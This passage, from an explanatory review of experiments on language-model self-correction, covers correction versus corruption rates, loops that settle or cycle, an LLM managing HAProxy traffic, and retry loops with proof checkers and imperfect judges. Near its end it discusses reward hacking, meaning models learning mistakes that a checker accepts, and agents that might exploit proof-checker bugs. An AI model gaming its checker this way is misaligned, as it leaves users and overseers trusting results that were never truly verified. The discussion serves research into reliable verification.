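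After this training, accuracy was 60.0 percent on the first attempt and 64.4 percent on the second. The correction rate rose from about 10 to 14.5 percent, while the corruption rate fell from 30 to 2.3 percent. Most of the improvement in the revision step therefore came from keeping right answers, as it did with the verify-first prompt. Unlike that prompt, the training also increased the share of mistakes the model fixed.

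SCoRe also outperformed two alternatives that use no self-critique. A model that Kumar and colleagues trained only to answer once reached 61.8 percent, 2.6 points below SCoRe's second attempt. They also compared two ways of using 32 responses per problem. Taking the most common of 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 answers and revising each one once raised it by 10.5.

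The method still depends on outside information during training, when a program compares every answer with the correct one and the reward builds some of that information into the model's weights. When the model later corrects itself, it no longer has access to the correct answers, but it has learned from thousands of graded answers which kinds need changing. Some evidence suggests that this ability may carry over to unfamiliar problems, since training on one set of programming tasks raised the gain from self-correction on another set from 3.0 to 12.2 points.

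In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to alternate between solving a problem and checking the solution until a check passes. Their Qwen2.5-Math-7B model went from 51.0 to 84.4 percent on the same 500 MATH problems. Most of this gain isn't evidence for self-correction, because the starting model lacked the usual training in following instructions, and the standard version with that training scored 83.2 percent. A comparison within the method is more relevant. It showed that reinforcement learning raised the share of wrong answers that the model fixed and lowered the share of right answers that it changed to wrong ones.

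Ma and colleagues also compared two ways of checking. When a model solved the problem again and compared the results, it accepted 91 percent of right answers but caught only 57 percent of wrong ones. When it checked the answer without solving the problem again, it accepted 83 percent of right answers and caught 68 percent of wrong ones. They suggest that the first solution influences the model too strongly when it solves the problem again. They trained their models with the second method because it was less biased towards accepting answers, though it was less accurate overall.

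### Models that check themselves as they write

Reasoning models, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, write out long workings before they answer, and often catch mistakes on the way. *Self-Correction Bench* found that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning did not share the other models' tendency to leave their own errors uncorrected. The ability to self-correct may not depend on this kind of training. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the partly written reasoning of several open models and let them continue. The models, including those without special training in long reasoning, often recovered, sometimes by acknowledging the error and sometimes by using the right value without mentioning it.

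A separate round of self-critique helps reasoning models less consistently. o3-mini improved, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 got slightly worse, and o1-preview lost almost five points on BoolQ. One likely reason is that these models already check their work before giving a first answer. The remaining mistakes are ones they failed to catch, while another round can still change right answers to wrong ones. Long reasoning also doesn't ensure that a model knows when it is right. In Hu's tests, smaller models trained to reason like DeepSeek R1 scored between 0.64 and 0.73, no better than ordinary models. Stronger models had overtaken all of these by late 2026, so current corruption rates may be lower.

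Agents that carry out tasks by using software sometimes recover from their own errors without help. If an agent looks at the screen after each action, its recovery is not evidence that self-critique works without outside information, because the screen provides such information. *When to Intervene?* (October 2026) studies how often agents recover without help. In one example, an agent booking a flight clicks on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and types "SEA" there. It recognises the problem at the next step and later reopens the airline's site to resume the search. The paper calls this self-recovery because nobody assisted the agent.

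## Experiments over many rounds

Over many rounds, a feedback loop can settle on a correct version of an answer, settle on a wrong one, alternate between versions, or drift, changing the text without returning to an earlier version. Accuracy can level off while individual answers keep changing, so experimenters have to track each text from round to round.

Some loops cannot drift forever. Suppose a model always revises the same text in the same way, remembers nothing from earlier rounds and never exceeds a fixed length. It can produce only finitely many texts, so it must eventually repeat one, and from then on it repeats the same sequence of texts. If the model picks its words partly at random, it can keep drifting indefinitely.

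### Settling

When a model repeatedly polishes prose, its edits soon become small or stop. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each, improving the style while keeping the content. At temperature zero, every abstract stopped changing, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, the edits shrank by about 60 percent each round until they levelled off at under 1 percent of the text. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared versions of ten abstracts and preferred the last version every time. But there is no single right way to write an abstract, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether loops settle on correct answers.

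Where a loop settles can depend on its instructions. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* tested loops of five or ten rounds, mostly with a 7-billion-parameter model, and found that performance levelled off within six rounds on average. When the researchers gave the model immoral instructions in every round, its internal states also settled, but on the toxic side. Immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8 of an otherwise moral conversation immediately made the internal states more toxic. The paper describes its results as convergence guarantees, but tests of at most ten rounds on a handful of tasks cannot guarantee how the model would behave in later rounds.

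Many loops that revise programs settle on a wrong version. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly revised their own programs in response to feedback. The first attempt produced 53 percent of the total gain in tests passed. In about 38 percent of the cases that never recovered, the model produced the same wrong program for ten attempts. When the model also saw the full history of its revisions, that share was about 49 percent, and recovery fell by 7.5 percentage points on the competition problems, which were the hardest set.

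The loop was 36 times as likely to fix a failed program if another first attempt at the same task had passed. It therefore mostly fixed programs for tasks that the model could also solve by starting again.

In other studies of code, too, most of the improvement came in the early rounds. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, returned execution errors to seven models for up to five attempts and found that all seven improved. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), models repaired code guided only by their own judgement, and most of their solutions came in the first two passes. In later passes they made similar changes to the same parts of the code. Allowing more reasoning did not help most of the models.

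### Alternating

In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) followed individual programs for up to 100 rounds of revision. They took 800 C++ programs, some correct and some not, that people had submitted to 20 competition problems, and told a small model to find and fix bugs. In each later round, the model received its own last revision, with no test results and no record of earlier versions.

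With some randomness in its output and one edit per round, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke a correct version 21.6 percent of the time and repaired an incorrect one 2.0 percent of the time in runs that began with a correct program. If those rates stayed constant, the formula c/(c + γ) implies that about 8 percent of the programs would be correct in the long run.

At temperature zero, many runs ended in a cycle. In one round, Gemini replaced l − k + 1 with l − k, reporting that the program miscalculated a length. In the next round, it reported a miscalculated length again and changed the line back. Some cycles included both correct and incorrect programs, so the user would get a working program only if the loop stopped in the right round. Cycles were more common with single edits than when the model rewrote the whole file. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model often has one preferred way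 to write a program, which it can produce when it rewrites everything, while single edits leave it working on code it treats as wrong.

In the length example, Gemini's loop cycles because Gemini reports a bug in both versions, which is a fault in the sensor. The rod-cutting operator's error similarly keeps changing sign while staying the same size, but that happens because the gain is so high that each correction overshoots.

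Alternation is clearer when models paraphrase repeatedly. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times, each time starting from the previous version. Each paraphrase tended to resemble the one from two rounds before. In one example, GPT-4o-mini kept switching between "safeguard" and "protection", and between "in this way" and "in this manner".

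The pattern persisted at higher temperatures, with changing prompts and with a rotation among four models. Even with a prompt for more varied grammar, versions two rounds apart differed by an edit distance of only 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas a single paraphrase changed the text by 0.68. Replacing 5 percent of the text with synonyms after each round barely weakened the cycle, while swapping words around weakened it more.

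Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to paraphrasing being reversible, since a sentence is a good paraphrase of its own paraphrase. The model also has to change something every time, and its preferences limit it to a few versions. When it had to avoid the last two versions, it cycled through three. This loop has no target and measures no error, so overcorrection cannot explain the cycles.

They found similar patterns in translation and text polishing. But their score measures how closely each version matches the one two rounds earlier, so a text that has stopped changing gets a perfect score. The high score for polishing may therefore partly reflect settling like that in GPT-5.5's abstracts.

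### Drifting

GPT-4o kept changing its own instructions when it repeatedly tried to improve them. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports that the length of these prompts stabilised at 200 to 300 words, but about 30 percent of each prompt's distinct words were new in every round. The model kept replacing its terminology and adding special cases even when nothing had gone wrong. The contrast with the abstracts may arise because an abstract has fixed content to preserve, whereas the model could keep inventing new principles for its own behaviour. This is a guess, because the experiments also used different models.

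Drift can also worsen one quality of an answer while another improves. In *GIER* (2025), a model repeatedly refined its selection of sentences that answer questions about privacy policies. Over five rounds it found more of the relevant sentences, but a growing share of its selection was irrelevant. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* attributes the declining security of repeatedly refined code to a similar drift. The feedback in such loops usually covers only whether the code compiles or passes its tests, so it does not correct losses of security.

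### A model that controls a live system

*Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (Chauhan and Pendyala, 2026) reports the experiment closest to classical control. A language model managed traffic through HAProxy, a program that distributes incoming web requests among several servers. Every ten seconds, the model read each server's error rate and could reduce the server's share of the traffic, "drain" it by sending it no new requests, or bring it back. About a third of the servers were faulty and failed on 5 percent of requests throughout the ten-minute run.

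One study tested 15 open models in 224 runs and compared each run with one in which nobody intervened. Models that used at least about 3 billion parameters for each word typically cut the failures that users saw by about 88 percent, and the best run cut them by 96.9 percent. Smaller models were unreliable, and one run produced nearly eight times as many failures as the run without intervention.

In 149 runs, the model at some point drained all the faulty servers and no healthy ones, but in 83 of those runs it had reversed that decision by the end. In 80.4 percent of all runs, at least one server went back and forth between drained and active. Faulty servers switched state 4.1 times per run on average, compared with 0.07 times for healthy ones.

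The design of the loop explains much of this behaviour. A drained server handles no new requests, so its error rate falls to zero whether or not anyone has repaired it. The model had instructions to restore traffic gradually once a server's error rate had stayed at zero for several intervals. A simple script that followed this rule would also keep bringing the faulty servers back. Checking servers from time to time is sensible in ordinary use, where they do recover, but in this test the fault never cleared, so every check exposed users to more errors.

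The loop also replaced one kind of failure with another. With the larger models in control, the slowest 5 percent of requests took at least 40.4 milliseconds, compared with 15.6 when nobody intervened, because the remaining servers had to handle all the traffic. The models had no data on users' waiting times. This is a clear case of redistribution because the comparison runs show what would have happened without the loop. But the delays don't depend on feedback, since an operator who permanently removed the same servers by hand would presumably cause similar ones.

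### Stopping, rolling back and damping

CyberCorrect, the GPT-4 loop whose severity score appeared in the discount example, has several protections. It runs for at most three rounds and stops early if the severity score changes by less than 0.05. If a revision raises the score by more than 0.1, the loop rolls back to the previous version. If an answer matches the one from two rounds earlier, the loop stops and returns the version with the lowest score. Wu and colleagues tested it on 440 reasoning tasks and removed the protections one at a time.

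| | Accuracy (%) | Tasks with overshoot (%) | Tasks with oscillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.4 | | |
| Majority of five answers, no feedback | 67.5 | | |
| Asking the model to reconsider | 61.2 | 22.7 | 14.5 |
| CyberCorrect | 79.8 | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| CyberCorrect without rollback | 77.1 | 15.6 | 4.2 |
| CyberCorrect without its stopping judge | 76.7 | 17.5 | 10.3 |

The overshoot figures depend on the loop's own severity score. Final accuracy is better evidence because it is measured against the known answers. Rollback prevented overshoot in about 33 tasks but added only about 12 right answers. An unchanged reading also counts as convergence, even if it is high, so the loop can stop on an answer that its detector scores as bad.

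The oscillation figures are also weak evidence of unstable feedback. A task counts as oscillating if the model changes its answer once and then changes it back. A model that flipped a coin between two answers in every round would do this in 37.5 percent of tasks over three revisions, even without feedback.

The test made it fairly easy for correction to help. GPT-4 got 58.4 percent of the tasks right without any correction, so to raise accuracy, a revision had to be only about 1.4 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one. Of the 440 tasks, 360 contained a planted error, and planted errors may differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself. CyberCorrect also beat the other methods on two public sets of questions, though by smaller margins. It needed an average of 14.7 model calls per task, nearly three times as many as the majority vote. The experiments used only GPT-4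 and Claude 3.5. Wu and colleagues describe control theory as a "design vocabulary" and offer no proof of stability.

Many stopping rules aim to save computing time. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026), three models improved their output less each round while the computation used grew steadily, and stopping at an optimised threshold worked better than running a fixed number of rounds. The abstract-polishing experiment suggests stopping when the edits become small. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proposes stopping when the meaning has stayed nearly the same for several rounds. Its researchers had earlier claimed to prove that a loop between a writer and a critic always converges on a single answer, but withdrew the claim because nobody has shown that each round brings different drafts closer together. The last two rules detect that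 a loop has settled, so they would also stop on a wrong program that comes back unchanged.

A rule that protects right answers has to estimate whether another round would fix more answers than it breaks. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) ask a checker about each answer several times and use its votes to estimate the probability that the answer is right. Their system stops once this probability reaches c/(c + γ), where c is the rate at which revision fixes wrong answers and γ is the rate at which it breaks right ones. At that level, expected fixes equal expected breaks. The system estimates both rates from up to 300 labelled revisions.

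On one GSM8K test, this rule ended 60.6 percentage points above a loop that always made five repairs, and it averaged only 0.72 repairs. The test was deliberately harsh, and some of the repair loops measured turned nearly 94 percent of right answers wrong in a round. Almost any rule that usually leaves answers alone would do well against a loop like that. The rule also becomes unreliable when the checker can barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The proposed alternative for such cases is to keep the current answer unless a new one gets clearly better votes.

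There is less evidence for damping, which makes each correction smaller or less frequent. Wang-Lin and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B's activations away from a direction associated with buggy code. The model then stopped editing, so it left every correct program intact but repaired none of the others. In the HAProxy study, a program limited the model to one server drain and a weight change of 50 points per step. Chauhan and Pendyala argue that these limits prevented disastrous overreactions, and in the logs, models did propose draining two or three servers at once. But every run used the limits, so the experiment cannot show how much they helped.

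### Gain and delay

Control theory predicts how gain and delay affect oscillation. In the rod-cutting loop, a constant error starts alternating forever when the gain reaches 2, and a longer delay generally makes a feedback loop swing more slowly and become unstable at a lower gain. To test this on a language model, an experimenter would have to change only the gain or only the delay. None of these experiments did so, and the alternation observed in them only resembles what the theory predicts.

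The bug-fixing study came closest to varying the gain. Steering Qwen2.5 towards the "buggy code" direction made it edit slightly more, but also made it try to replace lines that were not in the program. Those edits failed and the loop ended early, so stronger steering did not produce the growing swings that control theory would predict. The direction also changes how readily the model reports a bug, which is different from the size of its correction for a given error. Jiang and colleagues' word-count test measured gain more directly, and a similar setup could show whether models with higher gains oscillate.

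The HAProxy study offers a hint about the effects of delay. Turning on reasoning lengthened the typical interval between decisions from 10 to 12 seconds. Servers then switched state 8.6 times per run instead of 6.1, even though the model made fewer decisions. The extra switching could be a sign of harmful delay, but reasoning also changes the decisions themselves, and these runs ended with the right servers drained more often. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B at its highest reasoning setting, the interval grew to 18 seconds, and the typical reduction in failures was 74 percent, compared with 88.5 percent at the lowest setting. Chauhan and Pendyala attribute the drop to missed decisions, but they didn't vary the ten-second schedule independently, and they used a single random seed.

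In the Beer Game, a classic management exercise, four players pass orders up a supply chain from shop to factory. Deliveries arrive late, so small changes in demand grow into large swings in orders. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) found that language models playing the game can vary their orders even when demand and stock levels are identical, so some of the variation comes from randomness in the models. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) uses the same game to test whether sharing stock information reduces the swings, but that comparison doesn't vary the delays.

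Engineers already treat the model's response time as a delay in their designs. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, gives conditions for a system to stay stable when a model occasionally adjusts a faster controller. The faster controller must tolerate disturbances, and the model's errors must stay within a known limit, which is hard to establish for a language model. Under these conditions, the remaining deviation grows with that limit and with the time between the model's decisions. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) has the model choose settings once for each operator request and leaves the remaining control to a fast conventional controller.

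Researchers could test the effect of delay in the HAProxy setup by running the same model with reasoning turned off, adding a wait of 5, 10 or 20 seconds before each action, and counting how often servers switch state. They could then repeat the runs without the instruction to restore traffic. If that instruction causes most of the switching, removing it should stop the switching at every delay.

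## Experiments on retrying until a checker accepts

Some loops have the model retry until a separate checker accepts its answer. If the checker is sound, as a proof checker is, the loop cannot replace a right answer with a wrong one. This makes such loops the strongest counterexample to the idea that feedback only replaces some errors with others.

### Retrying with a sound checker

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four tasks. In the Game of 24, the model had to write a calculation that combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld was the same task with the names disguised. A program can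 check any answer to these tasks exactly.

The loops with feedback ran for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 either judged its own answers or received the program's verdict, sometimes with a report of the first error. In another version, GPT-4 received no feedback and got the original question repeatedly until the program accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says only "wrong" | Program reports first error | Same question up to 15 times | Same question up to 25 times |
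|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

In three of the four tasks, asking the same question 25 times worked better than 15 rounds of error reports. The comparison is reasonable despite the different counts, because each feedback prompt repeats the whole history and so uses more text. Most of the gain on these three tasks came from having many guesses and a program that recognised a correct one. In the fourth task, Blocksworld, error reports helped a great deal.

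When GPT-4 checked its own answers, its worst fault was rejecting right ones. In a separate test of its judgement on graph colouring, it accepted only 25 of 382 wrong answers but rejected 113 of 118 right ones. A loop with such a checker discards nearly every right answer and continues until it runs out of rounds. With a sound checker, the loop also runs out of rounds on a problem that GPT-4 never solves, but the user knows that no answer passed.

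Newer models benefit more from detailed feedback, though they do not use all of it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Llama models up to ten attempts at each question. After a wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and, for some question sets, a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. On AIME, a mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 percent with this feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

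Every model's accuracy still levelled off below what it would have reached by acting on all the good feedback. The best models fell 15 to 25 percent short on AIME and 3 to 8 percent short on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o4-mini classified Claude's uncorrected errors on four of the question sets and attributed 63 to 100 percent of them to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human reviewers agreed with 96 percent of the classifications they checked.

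Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also had models write 25 answers at a time and discard those already tried. This raised accuracy but did not close the gap. The models' confidence, their familiarity with the subject and the length of the reasoning did not explain the gap, and different models got stuck on different questions. The problem may be smaller now, since GPT-5.6 Sol almost always satisfied every rule in the word-count test, although adjusting a text's length is easier than competition mathematics.

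This loop revised only wrong answers, so it could not lower accuracy. The questions it left unsolved are evidence that some errors are hard to remove, but not that feedback adds new ones.

### What a proof checker leaves open

Proof checkers have now certified work too long for anyone to check by hand. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge made the proof with Claude in about 17 million lines of Lean. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

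Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posed about any such proof. Does the theorem as written in Lean mean the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematics? Do all the files compile? Is the result they establish really the one announced? And does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks every proof?

Software can answer the second and third questions. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Sutherland recorded that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched the one in Mathlib, the main Lean library.

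*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bug discoveries in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked. Developers responded by writing more checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. There are now 36. Breitner also wrote a formally verified checker, which accepted the Riemann proof.

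That leaves the first question, whether the formal statement has the intended meaning. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib. The risk of a mismatch is greater when a model also writes the statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as an interval that includes its endpoints, reaches a maximum. A translator may omit the condition that the set is not empty, which makes the statement false. Or it may swap two phrases, so that the statement means only that for every point there is a point where the function is at least as high. That is trivially true, because the two points can be the same. Lean accepts both as well-formed statements. A loop that retries until Lean accepts a proof would never finish with the false version, but it could easily finish with the trivial one.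 In a pilot study, 19 percent of a leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how Lean's feedback affects such errors. GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks, with and without the chance to see Lean's error messages and try again. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether each well-formed translation kept the original meaning.

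| | Without Lean's messages | With Lean's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts, and both judges find the meaning right | 45 | 127 |
| Lean rejects | 173 | 24 |
| Lean accepts, but the judges do not both find the meaning right | 9 | 76 |

Feedback reduced total failures from 182 to 100, but failures that Lean could not detect rose from 9 to 76. This is redistribution as defined at the start, because the same model translated the same statements and only the feedback differed.

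In one case from a version with extra tools, the textbook statement was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean statement looks the same, but it is false. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition without containing the identity.

The figure of 76 is probably too high, because the judges also reject some good translations. Three people reviewed all 67 translations that the judges had rejected in the version with extra tools, and confirmed 54 as wrong by majority vote. Retries do not always increase the number of statements with the wrong meaning, since they reduced it in the earlier test of DeepSeek V4-Pro.

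The newest models seem to make fewer such mistakes. In a single attempt, GPT-6 Astra produced well-formed statements 94.3 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 96.0 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of these statements for their meaning, but a second review found only 4 real errors and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2. That review did not cover the statements GPT-5.2 had accepted, and Opus 5.5 helped conduct it, so the models' true error rates remain unknown.

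A proof checker can accept a model's translation of a written proof even when the written proof is wrong. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a loop in which a model translates a written proof into Lean and revises the translation until Lean accepts it. Lean checks that the translation proves the theorem, not that it follows the original reasoning. In one example, a user correctly claimed that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, but factorised it wrongly as (x − 1)(x + 1)². GPT-6 Astra returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which confirmed the claim but not the user's proof of it.

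Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean version requires five. For another estimate, the Lean version uses a different bound and argument. They do not claim the paper is wrong, and the Lean proof establishes the theorem either way. But a mathematician who borrows an intermediate result from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it. This matters more as researchers start using Lean to claim a theorem before they write it up in a form that people can follow, a practice described in Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science.

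### The ceiling with an imperfect checker

Unit tests, language-model judges and reward models all accept some wrong answers. Suppose each attempt at a question is right with probability p. The checker accepts a share τ of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, so f is its false-accept rate. An attempt then produces an accepted right answer with probability τp and an accepted wrong one with probability f(1 − p). If the loop retries until the checker accepts something, the answer it returns is right with probability

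τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

If p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, then 300 of 1,000 attempts are right, and the checker accepts 270 of them. The other 700 are wrong, and it accepts 70 of those. So 270 of the 340 accepted answers, or 79 percent, are right. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept something, but they don't change this proportion.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer accepted (%) | Wrong answer accepted (%) | Nothing accepted (%) |
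|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0 | 7.0 | 66.0 |
| 3 | 56.6 | 14.7 | 28.7 |
| 10 | 78.2 | 20.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 79.4 | 20.6 | 0.0 |

To raise the ceiling to 95 percent with the same model and τ, a developer would need a checker that accepts only about 2 percent of wrong answers.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that this ceiling matters in practice. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, each with an original set of unit tests and a much larger extended set. The original tests served as the checker, and the extended tests showed which accepted programs were correct. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

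The formula treats every question as equally hard, but retries go mostly to hard questions because the easy ones pass early. If p is 0.03 instead of 0.3, only 22 percent of accepted answers are right, so later acceptances are less trustworthy than early ones. Stroebl and colleagues awarded one point for each correct program accepted and deducted up to eight for each wrong one. Even when they treated computing as free, the best limit on attempts was often below ten. For some weak models, it was zero when the penalty was high.

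### When judges share a mistake

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that a model can generate right answers that a selection method often fails to choose. Given enough samples, Llama 3 8B produced at least one right answer to 98 percent of a set of MATH problems. But a majority vote, which treats the most common answer as the correct one, was right on only about 43 percent.

A panel of different judges can make the same mistakes. Eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers that Llama 3.1 70B had given to 500 MATH problems. On average, a judge accepted about half of them. If the judges had made their mistakes independently at that rate, about 15 percent of the wrong answers would have passed at least six of the eight judges. Instead, a third of them did.

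A majority vote amplifies whatever most judges believe. If each judge has a 70 percent chance of accepting an answer, a majority of nine accepts it 90 percent of the time, and if each has a 30 percent chance, the majority accepts it only 10 percent of the time. Let T_k and F_k be the shares of right and wrong answers that a majority of k judges accepts. Iyengar proves that, for a given question, k judges give a lower ceiling than one exactly when

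F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1.

This follows from the formula for the ceiling, which depends only on the ratio of f to τ once p is fixed. Adding judges lowers the ceiling when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones.

On the MATH problems, replacing one judgement with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7 to 53.4 percent for wrong answers (a factor of 1.05) and from 93.1 to 95.5 percent for right answers (a factor of 1.03). The ceiling fell on 61 percent of the problems, but its average barely moved, and the share of problems solved changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, where fewer wrong answers fooled most of the judges, the majority vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share of questions solved by up to 4.8 percentage points. A developer can find out which case applies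 by testing the judges on a small set of labelled answers.

### Stronger models and stricter checkers

A checker's false-accept rate can rise when the model it checks improves. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs by Vicuna 7B, a weak early model, and 31 percent of those by GPT-4o. This is probably because a weak model's wrong programs often fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's remaining mistakes involve unusual inputs that the tests leave out.

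This seems to conflict with Stroebl and colleagues, who report that weaker models produce more "false positives". But they measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while f is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Suppose the tests accept every right program. If a weak model is right 10 percent of the time and f is 1.5 percent, about 12 percent of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90 percent of the time and f is 31 percent, about 3 percent of its accepted programs are wrong. The strong model is still safer to use, but the tests catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

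A checker that gives scores can be corrected by setting a separate pass mark for each model whose answers it checks. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B more often than wrong answers from the smaller 8B version. When Iyengar set the pass mark separately for each Llama model so that 90 percent of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 reward models accepted the 70B model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would give. Unit tests have no pass mark to adjust, so the only remedy is better tests.

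A higher pass mark reduces false acceptances but also rejects more right answers. Suppose a stricter version of the checker in the worked example accepts 2 percent of wrong answers instead of 10, and 45 percent of right ones instead of 90. The ceiling rises from 79 to 91 percent, but the chance that a single attempt produces an accepted right answer falls from 27 to 13.5 percent. A stricter checker therefore helps only when the loop allows more attempts. Iyengar found the same pattern for an agent that repairs bugs in real software. With one attempt per bug, a language-model checker with a pass mark of 0.5 reduced the share of bugs fixed from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the agent could not try again after the checker rejected a good repair. With four or more attempts, a strict pass mark worked better.

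Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, studied the same trade-off in language models that look for the first mistake in a mathematical solution. Prompting Qwen3 1.7B to be more critical raised the share of mistakes it located on GSM8K problems from 17.9 to 22.2 percent, but cut the share of right solutions it accepted from 96.4 to 76.7 percent. They then used a small probe to estimate from the model's activations whether each solution was right, and steered the activations to make the checker stricter or more lenient accordingly. Together with the critical prompt, this raised the two figures to 27.1 and 83.4 percent. Changing the strictness for every solution alike gives up one kind of accuracy for the other, but using extra information about each solution can improve both.

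More verdicts from the same checker did little to help it locate mistakes. On a harder set of competition problems, taking the majority of eight verdicts by Qwen3 8B raised the share of correct solutions it accepted from 78.6 to 92.1 percent, but raised the share of mistakes it located only from 18.0 to 18.8 percent.

### Which errors survive

Retrying can increase the number of undetected errors even though the checker never changes an answer. Suppose a model writes one program for each of 100 equally hard tasks. Thirty programs are right, 60 crash, and 10 run but contain a bug that the tests miss. Anyone who runs the programs will notice the crashes, so only 10 errors go undetected.

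Now a loop replaces each crashing program, retrying until the tests accept a replacement. The accepted replacements are right or have a hidden bug in the same three-to-one ratio as before, so the 100 tasks end with 75 right programs and 25 with hidden bugs. Total failures fall from 70 to 25, but hidden bugs rise from 10 to 25. GPT-5.2's translations into Lean changed in much the same way.

The loop accepts more programs, but the risk for each one is unchanged, since a quarter of accepted programs had a hidden bug before the loop too. In practice, the risk per program also rises, because the later acceptances come from harder tasks. Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong programs that passed their tests were also worse than correct ones at following naming and formatting instructions, which the tests did not check.

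Whether the loop helps users depends on what they would have done with the failures it replaced. If they would have used the crashing programs' output without noticing the problem, the loop prevents most of the harm. If they would have seen the crash and written the program themselves, the loop replaces some of their careful work with hidden bugs. A sound checker never accepts a program with the kind of bug it checks for, however many times the model tries. All of this assumes that the model doesn't change between attempts. A model that trains on the checker's verdicts can also learn to make mistakes that pass.

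## Experiments on loops that optimise or train against their own checker

In a simple retry loop, a failed attempt has no effect on the next one, so the checker's false-accept rate stays the same. In other loops, each verdict changes the next draft or the model's weights. The outputs then shift towards whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes it can't detect. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the task it stands for.

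A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose a model is right 30 percent of the time, and the checker accepts 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. Suppose the checker always accepts one kind of mistake and always rejects every other kind, so the accepted kind makes up 7 of every 100 answers at first. After each round, the model learns to produce answers in the same proportions as those the checker just accepted.

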